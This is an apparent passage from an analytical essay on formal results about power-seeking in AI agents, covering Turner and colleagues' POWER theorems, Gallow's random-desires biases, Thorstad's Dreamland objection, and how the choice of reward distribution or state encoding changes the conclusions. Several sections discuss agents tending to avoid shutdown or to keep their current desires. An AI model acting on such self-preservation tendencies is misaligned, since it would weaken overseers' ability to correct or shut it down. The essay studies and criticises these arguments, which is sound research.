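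### POWER as an average over reward functions

Turner and colleagues' title says that optimal policies tend to seek power, and their formal measure of power is cardinal too. They start from the dispositional view of power, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If *V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) is the highest value an agent with reward function *R* can get when it starts in state *s*, then the average of *V*\* over a distribution of reward functions measures how useful it is to be in *s*. Two adjustments give the definition of POWER:

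$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so the quantity stays finite as γ approaches 1. The rewards must be bounded to ensure that the average exists.

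In a terminal state the agent can only stay where it is, so it gets the same reward at every step. POWER is then the expected value of one reward, which is 1/2 under uniform i.i.d. reward. If the agent can instead either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it will choose the better of the two, so POWER is the expected maximum of two uniform draws, which is 2/3. Turner and colleagues compare these two values to show that POWER agrees with intuition.

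If reward is *u*² instead, the expected value of one reward is the integral of *x*² from 0 to 1, or 1/3. The larger of two uniform numbers has density 2*x*, so the expected maximum reward is the integral of 2*x*³, or 1/2. The advantage of the state with two options therefore grows from a third to a half. That state has more POWER on every scale, because the best of two rewards is at least as good as either. With reward *u*^*k*, the expected values are 1/(*k*+1) for one option and 2/(*k*+2) for two, so for large *k* the second option nearly doubles the state's POWER. A statement such as "this action increases the agent's power by a third" therefore has no meaning unless the distribution is specified.

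Changing the scale can also change how states rank by POWER. Suppose one state gives access to two places where the agent can stay, and another gives access to three circular routes, each through three states of its own. For a patient agent with uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 0.667 and the second 0.642. On a very steep scale, where each state is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the first has 0.19 and the second 0.232. The ranking reverses because good states are now rare, so having nine chances of finding one instead of two outweighs collecting its reward only every third step. Being able to stay put matters more than the extra chances when good rewards are common.

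Turner and colleagues give a more extreme example, using distributions that are not symmetric between states. If the reward is certain to be 1 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, the terminal state has the most POWER. They conclude that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution. Comparing each distribution with its permutations deals with distributions that favour particular states, but it does not help us choose between uniform and steep rewards in the routes example, because permuting the states leaves an i.i.d. distribution unchanged.

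Tarsney finds a related limit without using POWER. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree with a utility for each final outcome, and proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. So unless we know something about an agent's final goals, the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't help us predict how it will choose between some pairs of options. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

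POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to reach every outcome available to it. Turner and colleagues note that, on this assumption, a person choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket. In their example, one state leads to two end states by common actions. A second state leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by a single action out of 10^(10^10). Under uniform reward, the second state has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent there that has not found the rare actions can reach only one end state, and its expected reward is 1/2. They therefore define a version of POWER that averages over the policies the agent has.

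### More POWER but optimal less often

Turner and colleagues' Proposition B.1 shows that optimal policies need not seek POWER, even though POWER measures how useful a state is on average. The proof uses the environment with the northern detour. Going north keeps three places within reach and going northeast keeps two, but north is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for northeast. Under uniform i.i.d. reward, with γ approaching 1, the state to the north still has the higher POWER, at 3/4 (the expected maximum of three draws) against 2/3 (the expected maximum of two).

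Turner and colleagues' explanation is that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal value, while optimality probability behaves more like a median. For a third of reward functions, the best place is the one that only the northern route reaches. By going north, agents with these reward functions gain the difference between the best and second-best of three rewards, which is 1/4 on average. For the other two thirds, going north adds a single step, which makes almost no difference to a very patient agent with an unlimited future. The average gain across all reward functions is a third of 1/4, or 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. The minority's large gains therefore determine which state has more POWER, even though the majority's slight preference determines which action is usually optimal.

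Changing the scale affects only the POWER figures. If reward is *u*², they become 3/5 and 1/2, but the optimality probabilities are still 1/3 and 2/3, because they depend only on which of the three places ranks first. Predicting what an agent will do requires the probabilities. POWER measures how much a position would be worth on average to an agent whose goals we don't know. Both are reasonable things to ask about, but the claim that "agents tend to seek power" conflates them, and the proposition is a good reason to treat them separately.

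### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask a similar question about a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Instead of states that an agent visits over time, he considers "worlds", complete ways for things to turn out. A desire function *D* assigns each world a number that measures how well it satisfies the agent. The agent picks the act *A* with the highest expected utility,

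$$\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W),$$

where *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is the probability of world *W* if the agent does *A*. Mathematically, an even lottery between two worlds is the same as alternating between two states, so the earlier example carries over.

Gallow puts a probability distribution on desires. He assumes that every world has the same expected desirability μ, that a world's desirability is as likely to be a given amount above μ as below it, and that we can learn nothing about one world's desirability from another's. He calls desires that meet these conditions "sampled randomly". If every world's desirability also has the same normal distribution (the bell curve), he calls the desires "sampled normally".

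He also assumes that the worlds are detailed enough to include the agent's own choice, so no world can result from two different acts. Otherwise, if the agent could bring about any of several worlds for certain, a lottery over those worlds could never be strictly better than every sure option, because an average never exceeds its largest value. When the choice is part of the world, the agent may like not knowing what comes next, and any act can be uniquely best.

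With random desires, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as *B* to *A*, whatever the two acts are. Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, but a shorter proof uses the symmetry of his conditions. They make each desire function as likely as its reflection about μ, and reflecting the function reverses the agent's preference between *A* and *B*.

With three or more acts, the probabilities need no longer be equal. Under normal desires with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of *A* has mean μ and standard deviation

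$$\sigma\,\lVert P_A\rVert = \sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

The square root is 1 if the act leads to one world for certain and gets smaller as the probability spreads over more worlds, because high and low rewards partly cancel. An act whose expected reward varies more is more likely to rank highest. It is also more likely to rank lowest, but this doesn't matter because the agent chooses the highest-ranked act. Gallow's first result is therefore a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

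For a numerical example, let one act lead to a certain world while each of two others is an even lottery over two worlds of its own. The expected utilities have standard deviations σ, 0.707σ and 0.707σ. The certain act beats each lottery with probability 1/2. Its margins over the two lotteries have a correlation of 2/3, as both contain the certain act's utility, and the probability that both are positive is

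$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin(2/3)}{2\pi} \approx 0.366.$$

Each lottery is best with probability 0.317. The bias is modest, and Gallow stresses that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives without being likely. He notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but 500,000,000 is still an unlikely answer.

The direction of this bias depends on the scale. Keep the three acts and the independent worlds, and change only the common distribution of desirability:

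| Desirability of a world | Certain act is best | Each lottery is best |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.366 | 0.317 |
| Uniform (*u*) | 0.383 | 0.308 |
| log *u* | 0.424 | 0.288 |
| −log(1 − *u*) | 0.313 | 0.344 |

In the last row, the certain act is best less than a third of the time, so the agent is biased towards leaving things to chance. Very good worlds stand out on this scale, and a lottery over two worlds has two chances of including one. The ranking of the five worlds alone limits the probability that the certain act is best to between 1/5 and 8/15. The lower end of that range also conflicts with another of Gallow's results, that each of *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of being chosen, which is 1/4 for three acts.

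These results are consistent with Gallow's proofs, since neither logarithmic scale meets his symmetry condition, but they show how much that condition contributes. He justifies it by saying that we have no more reason to expect a world's desirability to exceed μ by some amount than to fall short of it by the same amount. This again applies the principle of indifference to one description of desirability, and the exponential of *D* isn't symmetric when *D* is. The best defence is probably that every desire is as likely as its reverse, which would imply the symmetry, and that reversing a desire keeps the proportions between the gaps in desirability. But it isn't obvious why a process that produces agents would produce each agent and its opposite equally often.

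### Keeping desires and keeping options

Gallow's other two biases are less sensitive to scale. The second is a bias towards preserving one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires to ones that prefer *a*. If it changes them, it will certainly get the world with new desires and *a*. If it keeps them, it will get the better of two worlds, old desires with *a* or old desires with *b*. Gallow shows that the agent is then more than 50 percent likely to keep its desires. If the values of the three worlds share a continuous distribution, the probability is 2/3, because each world is equally likely to rank first and two of them involve keeping the old desires. He doesn't claim that the result holds for every decision about changing one's desires.

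The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, the agent is offered a prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits for the next one. With *n* prizes whose values are drawn from the same continuous distribution, the first is the best with probability 1/*n*, so the agent waits with probability 1 − 1/*n*. This example has the same structure as the shutdown example, so changing the scale makes no difference.

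Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should handle such sequences of choices. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, while a "sophisticated" agent predicts what its later self will choose and plans around that. Gallow finds the bias in both kinds of agent. A resolute agent usually waits because only one plan takes the first prize, and a sophisticated agent usually waits because the first prize has to be better than every other prize.

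Gallow warns against reading this as a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. The roulette branch contains many more possible plans, so a resolute agent with normal desires will probably pull the trigger, other things being equal. A sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option. Staying alive and having more choices ahead coincide in Pac-Man because of the game's design. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, technology or better cognitive abilities, which were also on Bostrom's list, and he concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

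### Replies to the choice of distribution

Gallow posted a draft of the argument in *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment in 2023. He justifies the distribution with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an intelligent agent could have more or less any final goal. He argues that if this is true, and nobody has designed the agent's desires, we should treat them as a random sample that doesn't favour some desires over others. When readers objected, he answered that this was the most natural distribution he could come up with, that he had meant it as a charitable reading of the thesis, and that anyone who disliked it should propose another. This is a fair challenge to people who say that "most" goals lead to power-seeking, since they need some distribution too, but it doesn't show that the natural choice is unique.

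One reader accepted the distribution but questioned Gallow's conclusion. The result that any two acts are equally likely to be preferred also applies to complete plans, but instrumental convergence concerns the first step. Suppose there are 100 equally predictable plans, and 99 begin by improving the agent's technology. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be preferred, yet under i.i.d. continuous desires the best plan begins with technology 99 times in 100. Gallow replied that the greater number of such plans makes it more likely that one of them is best, but their lower predictability makes it less likely, and he did not know which effect would be larger in the reader's example. The objection seems to succeed against using the pairwise result to deny convergence. The effect of predictability changed direction between the rows of the last table.

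Another reader rejected the whole approach, arguing that any measure over goals is arbitrary at best and perhaps incoherent, except the one that describes how often actual training procedures produce each goal. The reader added that nobody has shown this measure to be dangerous. Tarsney still uses the idea of a random goal. He makes weaker assumptions, which do not include independence, and still finds a sense in which power is a convergent instrumental goal. He describes this as a partial vindication of one premise of the argument for catastrophic risk, and he doesn't defend the whole argument.

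Several readers called independence the least realistic condition. They argued that worlds that share most of their features should get similar values, and one suggested a distribution in which desirability varies smoothly from each world to its neighbours. An agent that wants paperclips is unlikely to value two worlds full of paperclips equally but value a third far more when it differs from them by only one grain of sand. If the agent values all three almost equally, counting them as three separate draws gives paperclip worlds three chances to get the highest value.

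## Changing what counts as a state

As with the three paperclip worlds, we can count the endings of the shutdown example in more than one way. Until now a single state has stood for shutdown, but suppose the agent can choose between *m* shutdown states and *n* surviving ones. With i.i.d. continuous reward, each of the *m* + *n* states is equally likely to rank first, so

$$P(\text{some shutdown state is optimal}) = \frac{m}{m+n}.$$

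With one ghost ending and two fruits, the probability that a ghost ending is optimal is 1/3. If the player could also choose one of ten background colours for the game-over screen, and reward functions could distinguish the colours, the probability would be 10/12. Changing the scale of reward would still not affect it. The colours create the same partition problem as England, Scotland and Wales did in the earlier example.

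Splitting the shutdown state makes shutdown more likely to be optimal only if the agent can choose among the new states. If chance picks the colour, dying is worth the average of *m* rewards. Under uniform reward, that average beats both fruits with probability 1/4 + 1/(12*m*), so the probability that shutdown is optimal falls from 1/3 towards 1/4 as *m* grows.

Chance can split the surviving states too. In an online discussion of the theorems, a reader proposed a version of Pac-Man in which one ghost always moves at random. If the state includes the ghost's position, a surviving player keeps changing state and collects the average reward over all the positions. Suppose the ghost spends equal time in each of *g* positions, whichever fruit the player has chosen. Under uniform reward, dying is optimal with probability 0.383 when *g* is 2, and the probability approaches 1/2 as *g* grows. In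 the limit, both fruits are worth the mean reward, so dying is optimal whenever its own reward exceeds the mean. The probability of this is 0.632 if reward is log *u*, and 0.368 if it is −log(1 − *u*). The theorems don't cover this case or the robot that alternates between its workplace and its charger. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy.

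### The Dreamland Problem

Thorstad uses state splitting as an objection. He starts with an environment where the agent makes one irreversible choice between a left-hand room, a right-hand room and a shutdown state. The right-hand room has an entrance and two further places, and the agent can stay in either place or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent can't stay in one of its two places. The theorems imply that most reward functions favour either room over shutdown.

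Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave once it enters. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Thorstad argues that if Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it over entering either room.

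He relies on Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues, which has two conditions. First, the agent can reach the states in question only by choosing the room or Dreamland at the start. This holds because nobody can leave either. Second, we must be able to swap the names of some pairs of states so that every pattern of visits available in the room becomes one available in Dreamland. A pattern of visits records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted.

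This second condition requires Dreamland to have states where the agent can stay. In the right-hand room, an agent can settle in one place forever. If the agent had to move at every step in Dreamland, it would always divide its time between at least two states, and renaming states can't turn two into one. If the agent can stay in any state, Dreamland needs only three states to match the right-hand room, one for the entrance and two for the places. Dreamland then offers strictly more than the room, because the agent can also stay at the entrance.

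Being favoured over each room separately does not guarantee that Dreamland is favoured over both together. For a patient agent, though, we can calculate a lower bound on the probability that entering Dreamland is optimal. Suppose the agent can stay in *d* states in Dreamland and four places in the rooms. Under any continuous i.i.d. distribution, the best of these *d* + 4 options is in Dreamland with probability *d*/(*d* + 4), and entering Dreamland is then optimal. The bound is 5/9 when *d* is 5 and 99 percent when *d* is 396. Thorstad is correct about what follows from the theorems.

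Thorstad presents the result as a dilemma. Defenders of the theorems can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat is not durable (his term for hard to fix), because developers could avoid it by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he points out that it abandons the counting argument. If a vast network of sheep-counting states is worth about as much to an agent as one shutdown state, we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

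The first option seems less attractive than he makes it sound. Adding Dreamland to the environment adds entries to every reward function, and the calculation above draws their values afresh from the same distribution as the others. A robot that already wants to deliver parcels wouldn't start wanting to count sheep just because there were 396 ways to do it. Teaching agents about Dreamland would work only if their rewards for its states varied as much as their rewards for everything else, and hardly anyone believes that. So the argument depends on the second option.

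### Giving similar states similar rewards

If near-identical states should get similar rewards, then rewards can't be i.i.d., because the reward of one state carries information about the reward of another. To see how much this matters, suppose there are one shutdown state and two surviving states, each with a normally distributed reward of the same mean and variance. The survivors' rewards have correlation *r*, and the shutdown reward *S* is independent of both.

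Shutdown is best if its margins over the two survivors, *S* − *A* and *S* − *B*, are both positive. If every reward has variance 1, each margin has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 + *r*, because they share *S* and because *A* and *B* are correlated. The correlation between the margins is therefore (1 + *r*)/2, and the standard formula for two normal variables gives

$$P(\text{shutdown is best}) = \frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+r}{2}\right).$$

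| Correlation between the survivors | Shutdown is best with probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 |
| 0.9 | 0.449 |
| 0.99 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 1/2 |

At *r* = 1 the two survivors always have the same reward, so they count as one state. At intermediate values of *r*, they count as between one and two states. We have to choose a value of *r*, but we don't have to decide whether the cherry and the apple are "really" different outcomes.

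If all three rewards are equally correlated with one another, shutdown is still best with probability 1/3, because the shared part raises or lowers them all together. The probability changes if the survivors' rewards are more correlated with each other than with shutdown's. The distribution is then no longer exchangeable, since relabelling the states changes which pair is correlated. If *r* is 0.5 but shutdown belongs to the correlated pair, it is best with probability 0.308. Averaging over the three possible pairs gives 1/3 again, but in two of them a fruit's reward is more correlated with the ghost ending's than with the other fruit's.

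The same approach makes Dreamland much less attractive. Consider an agent that can choose freely among a million Dreamland states and a single surviving state. If all the rewards are independent and normal, the best state is almost certain to be in Dreamland. If the rewards of any two Dreamland states have a correlation of 0.99 and the surviving state's reward is independent of them, the probability is only about 0.63. The number of states matters far less in this case, but it still has an effect because the highest of a million slightly different rewards is noticeably higher than a typical one.

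This defence of the theorems seems right about Dreamland, but it must assume that the shutdown states get similar rewards and the surviving states get different ones. If we instead treat "the agent is still running" as the shared feature and give all the surviving states almost the same reward, shutdown is optimal about half the time, however many surviving states there are. There is a good case against doing so, because a deactivated agent does nothing, whatever colour the screen is, while a running one can bring about very different things. But that case depends on which differences agents are likely to care about, and we can't learn that from the number of states.

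### Letting the agent's design settle the list

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorems, has argued that the list of states is not a matter of choice. His blog post *MDPs are not subjective* (MDP is short for Markov decision process) responds to several people who had told him that the results depend on subjective modelling decisions. By their reasoning, one could model the ghost that kills Pac-Man as "secretly being 5 googolplex different terminal states".

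Turner replies that anyone who trains an agent has to specify what it receives as input and what it can do. The inputs might be camera images or game screens, and the actions might be the numbers 1 to 10, sent to the motors. If what the agent sees next depends only on its current input and action, these encodings and the world's behaviour determine the states and the transitions between them. The claim about 5 googolplex states is then a false claim about the encoding. He grants that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

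That is a good answer to someone who invents states for a particular agent, but it also allows the conclusion to reverse when the encoding changes. In an exchange on the forum version of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, one commenter objected that somebody has to choose the encoding, so the subjectivity has only moved there. Pac-Man could have just three states (the start, the red ghost and living happily ever after), and then going right would no longer be power-seeking.

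Turner answered that to predict what agents will do, we should consider the encodings that developers might supply, decide which goals we expect for each, and apply the theorems to each case. He wasn't claiming that there is one correct architecture. He also found it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but he did not claim it there. On this view, our uncertainty about the encoding is ordinary uncertainty about what people will build. The proposal gives the word "state" a definite meaning, but it requires facts about developers before we can count anything.

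Even a fixed encoding may not match the words we use for outcomes. In the version of Pac-Man that Turner and colleagues describe, the game-over state shows the final configuration of the game, so deaths in different places are different states. They argue that the player will tend not to go left into the ghost, because the other directions can lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes, though some of those may be deaths too. Their corollary that patient agents tend not to end up in any given one of these states supports the claim that the player tends to avoid this particular death. To conclude that the player tends to survive, we would also have to compare the number of ways to die with the number of ways to go on living.

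### Merging states that behave alike

If arbitrary splitting causes the problem, we might be able to undo it by merging states that behave the same way. Bisimulation, a standard test in computer science, puts two states in the same group if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. MDP homomorphisms are more flexible because they also let us rename the actions in each state. If all the states in Dreamland had the same reward, either method would reduce them to a single state, since the agent can't leave Dreamland.

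But both tests use the reward, and we want a list of states before we draw a reward function. If we leave reward out, we can put every state of the environment in a single group. This passes the test because every action leads from the group back to itself with probability 1. The ghost, the cherry, the apple and the start of the game then become one state, and the agent has no choice to make. If we instead draw rewards from a continuous i.i.d. distribution before applying the test, no two states have exactly the same reward, so nothing merges and every arbitrary split remains.

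A stricter test would merge two states only when swapping their names, and renaming actions if necessary, leaves every transition probability unchanged. It merges the ten colours of the game-over screen, as we would like. In the version of Pac-Man with a corridor, it also merges the cherry and the apple, because the player reaches both from the corridor and stays in either forever. The ghost ending stays separate because the player reaches it directly from the start. That leaves one way of dying and one way of living, so a patient agent prefers each with probability 1/2. Without the corridor, all the endings are interchangeable, so the test merges the ghost with the fruit.

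To merge the colours without merging the fruits, we have to label the states and say which labels matter. Most people would merge only the colours, and for most purposes they would be right. But colour and fruit play the same role in the dynamics, so this choice needs some other justification, such as knowledge of what agents are likely to want.

### Rewarding actions and whole histories

All the reward functions so far have assigned numbers to states. In many reinforcement learning problems, they assign numbers to pairs of a state and an action instead, which changes how many draws each outcome gets.

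Suppose an agent has two buttons and can be in a shutdown state or in either of two places in a room. In the room, one button keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other place. In the shutdown state, neither button does anything. If each state has its own reward, a patient agent prefers whichever of the three states has the highest reward, and shutdown is optimal with probability 1/3.

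If an independent reward is drawn for each button in each state, the deactivated agent gets the higher of two draws, because it can press either button. An agent in the room can collect either place's reward for staying, or alternate between the places and collect the average of the two rewards for moving. Under uniform reward, shutdown is optimal with probability 0.435. On any scale, the probability lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If shutdown is given only one reward, on the grounds that a deactivated agent doesn't press buttons, the probability under uniform reward falls to 0.271.

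Rewarding whole histories can have a much larger effect. For example, an agent might first choose between "off" and "on" and then press one of two buttons ten times. If it chooses "on", each press turns a light red or green, depending on the button. If it chooses "off", the light stays dark.

| What gets an independent reward | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | "Off" is optimal with probability |
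|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour of the light | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Whole sequence of colours | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,025 |
| Whole sequence of colours and button presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

The agent and its environment are the same in all three rows. Rewarding sequences of observations makes the agent overwhelmingly likely to stay on, because switching off leaves only one sequence available. Adding the agent's own actions to the history removes this tendency. Each of the 2,048 possible sequences of actions is equally likely to be the best one, so we can't predict any of the agent's choices. Turner likewise concludes that most reward functions that can depend on the full history of actions favour no particular kind of behaviour, because for any sequence of actions, it is easy to write a reward function that makes it optimal.

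The commenter whose objection prompted his post, ofer, had found a way to include such histories in the states themselves. Suppose an agent records every action it takes in a blog that nobody reads, and we include the blog's content in the state. Then no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the diagram of the environment becomes a tree with equally many branches at every fork. If the blog keeps recording actions even after the agent loses its influence on the world, staying active no longer gives access to more states. In the discussion, ofer argued that such a log does nothing and shouldn't make instrumental convergence disappear.

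Turner accepted that the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears for most reward functions over the enlarged states, but he denied that this affects his original claim. If we start with independent rewards for the original states and then add the log, the log doesn't affect the reward, so the optimality probabilities and the tendency to avoid shutdown stay the same. The result changes only if we draw new, independent rewards for every combination of an original state and a log. The conflicting answers about the cube factory arose in the same way.

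That resolves the apparent contradiction, but it leaves open which description should get the independent rewards. The obvious choice is the one without the log, but ofer replied that the world may contain a log anyway. If the environment's laws are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present state is enough to recover everything the agent has done, unless two of its actions have exactly the same effect. A list of the positions of all the atoms might contain such a record without anyone adding it. Turner thought that a log that keeps recording the choices of a destroyed agent would be a very unusual object, and that a security camera, for example, wouldn't do this. For ofer, it was enough that the agent could keep choosing while its body was stuck in a box and could affect only a tiny part of the world.

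Turner and his opponent both expected real goals to be less arbitrary than rewards drawn independently for each of these detailed states. Turner wrote that the goals we might want to give an agent are very structured, and he still expected instrumental convergence to exist in practice. His opponent wanted to weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, giving simpler ones more weight. Both views seem reasonable, but neither follows from counting states.

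### The vase and the one-way street

One forum reader tested the theorems on a car in a one-way street, where at each point the driver can stay or move forward but never go back, and the last point stands for shutdown. Moving forward always gives up an option. On a street with five points and i.i.d. reward, a patient agent at the first point still moves on with probability 4/5, because that is the chance that the highest reward lies further along. Turner replied that such agents still tend not to end up at the last point, which is true, since only a fifth of them do. But that fraction depends on how many points are marked on the street, and with nine it would be a ninth.

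The longest dispute was about a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking it, since this would strictly reduce the available options. A reader called this a counterexample to their own theory, arguing that an agent that doesn't care about the vase has no reason to avoid breaking it. The reader added that for every reward function that favours keeping the vase intact, swapping the rewards of "intact" and "broken" in every state gives one that favours breaking it. Turner answered that an agent can do strictly more with an intact vase, including break it later. He then clarified that he had meant only that most agents won't break it immediately, and the reader rejected that too.

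A small model shows how much of this disagreement is real. A robot steps into a room and either breaks the vase on its way in or leaves it alone. At each later step it can stay where it is or move to any of the room's *k* places, and it can break the vase as it does so. Each place counts as two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. All 2*k* states have i.i.d. continuous rewards, and the robot discounts future reward only slightly, with γ just below 1.

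For half of all reward functions, the favourite state has a broken vase, so half of the agents eventually break it, as the reader's swap implies. Whether they do so immediately is a separate matter. If the favourite state is the place by the door with the vase broken, the robot breaks the vase on its way in. If the favourite is a broken-vase state elsewhere in the room, it can break the vase now or on the next step without arriving any later. It then makes the choice that gives the higher reward for its single step by the door, which is equally likely to be either. The probability that breaking the vase immediately is optimal is therefore

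$$\frac{1}{2k} + \frac12\cdot\frac{k-1}{2k} = \frac{k+1}{4k}.$$

With one place, this probability is 1/2, so neither choice is more likely to be optimal. Being able to break the vase later adds nothing in that case, because an agent that wants it broken should break it at once. With two places, the probability is 3/8, and it approaches 1/4 as the room gets larger. So Turner's clarified claim is right in this model whenever there is more than one place, even though half of the agents still end up with a broken vase.

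None of this answers the reader's first point, about agents that don't care whether the vase breaks. Such agents have probability zero under a continuous i.i.d. distribution, because "by the door with the vase intact" and "by the door with the vase broken" never get exactly the same reward. But it is easy to imagine a robot whose reward depends only on where it is. A list of *k* places describes its goals completely, and it will break the vase if the shortest route goes through it.

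## Rewards built from features, and reward functions that are equivalent

The robot that cares only about where it is has a reward function that depends on one feature of the state. Designers often build reward functions in this way. They list some features, give each a weight and add up the results. If φ(*s*) is the list of features of state *s* and *w* the list of weights, the reward is

$$R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s).$$

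When reward is a weighted sum of features, two states with the same features get the same reward, so ten game-over screens that differ only in colour count as one unless colour is a feature. A distribution over reward functions then becomes a distribution over weights. Splitting a state arbitrarily no longer changes this distribution, but someone still has to choose the features and their units.

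### Directions and cones

Suppose a kitchen robot can shut down, make a litre of soup or bake a loaf of bread. If the features are litres of soup, with weight *w*₁, and loaves of bread, with weight *w*₂, the three options have feature totals (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) and are worth 0, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Shutdown is optimal when neither weight is positive. Soup is optimal when *w*₁ is positive and at least as large as *w*₂. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change these comparisons, so the weight vectors that make an option optimal form a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. With two features, each cone is a wedge with its tip at the origin.

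If all directions of the weight vector are equally likely, an option's optimality probability is the angle of its wedge divided by 360 degrees. The shutdown wedge spans 90 degrees, so shutdown has probability 1/4. The soup and bread wedges meet on the diagonal where the weights are equal, and each spans 135 degrees, so soup and bread each have probability 3/8.

We can also find these angles by plotting the options as points. The best option is the point farthest in the direction of the weight vector, and a corner with an interior angle of α degrees is the farthest point for 180 − α degrees of directions. The three options form a triangle with angles of 90, 45 and 45 degrees, so they are best for 90, 135 and 135 degrees of directions. A fourth option of half a litre and half a loaf would lie on the side between soup and bread, so it could never be strictly better than both. Turner and colleagues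 call such options dominated and can ignore them in their results.

Rewards for individual states are a special case in which each state is its own feature, and the feature's total is the discounted number of visits to that state. In the shutdown example, relabelling the states can turn any of the *n* + 1 cones into any other, so each cone takes up 1/(*n*+1) of the directions.

Researchers use priors on weights in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) describes experts whose weights are unknown and may differ from one expert to another. Its base distribution draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This favours no direction in weight space, so for the kitchen robot it would give probabilities of exactly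 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 before any observations.

### Soup in decilitres

If we measure the soup in decilitres instead of litres, the feature totals become (0,0), (10,0) and (0,1), and soup is better than bread when 10*w*₁ exceeds *w*₂. The boundary between their wedges moves from 45 degrees to arctan 10, or about 84.3 degrees.

| Unit for soup | Shutdown | Soup | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litre | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
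| Decilitre | 1/4 | 0.484 | 0.266 |

If flipping the sign of either weight leaves the distribution unchanged, both weights are negative with probability 1/4, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4 in any units. There is also a 1/4 probability that only soup's weight is positive, which makes soup optimal, and the same probability that only bread's is. In the remaining quarter, both weights are positive, and the units determine how that probability is divided between soup and bread. Soup's total probability of being optimal can therefore be anything between 1/4 and 1/2.

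As with the cube factory, the contradiction comes from applying indifference twice, once to the weight per litre and once to the weight per decilitre. If we apply it only to the weight per litre, and divide that weight by ten to get the weight per decilitre, we still get 3/8 for soup.

Standardizing the features, for instance by dividing each by its spread over all states, is only a partial remedy, because the spread depends on which states are on the list and how often each counts. It also doesn't help with duplicated features, which create the partition problem for features instead of states. Suppose the robot has 100 gauges on its soup pot, all showing the same number of litres, and each reading gets an independent standard normal weight. The litre of soup is then worth the sum of 100 weights, which has a standard deviation of 10, and soup is optimal with probability 0.484 again.

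The sign symmetry also depends on the list of features. We could describe the same options by the number of dishes made and the number of loaves, so that soup is (1,0) and bread is (1,1). This list gives the same reward functions as litres and loaves. But the right angle of the triangle is now at soup instead of shutdown, so a uniform direction gives shutdown 3/8, soup 1/4 and bread 3/8. The common weight on dishes makes the values of soup and bread correlated, which raises the probability of shutdown, as in the previous section. By combining the features in other ways, we can turn the triangle into any other triangle, and so give the three options any probabilities below 1/2 that add up to 1.

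In some problems, the probability that an option is optimal depends on which signs the weights can take, but not on the units. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end. In one of their cases, a player who stays in the first room can finish with nothing or a key, while one who leaves can finish with a sword or both items. These four outcomes form a square. Changing the units stretches it into a rectangle, which keeps the right angles, so if the direction of the weight vector is uniformly distributed, each outcome is optimal with probability 1/4 and leaving is optimal with probability 1/2. Turner and Tadepalli assume positive weights, though, which makes having both items the best outcome, so an optimal player who can reach all four outcomes always leaves the room. Whether "most" reward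 functions favour leaving therefore depends on whether negative weights are allowed.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

Only the direction of the weights mattered above because multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it either, as long as the agent goes on receiving the constant after shutdown. (If the payments stop at shutdown, a positive constant is a reason to survive.)

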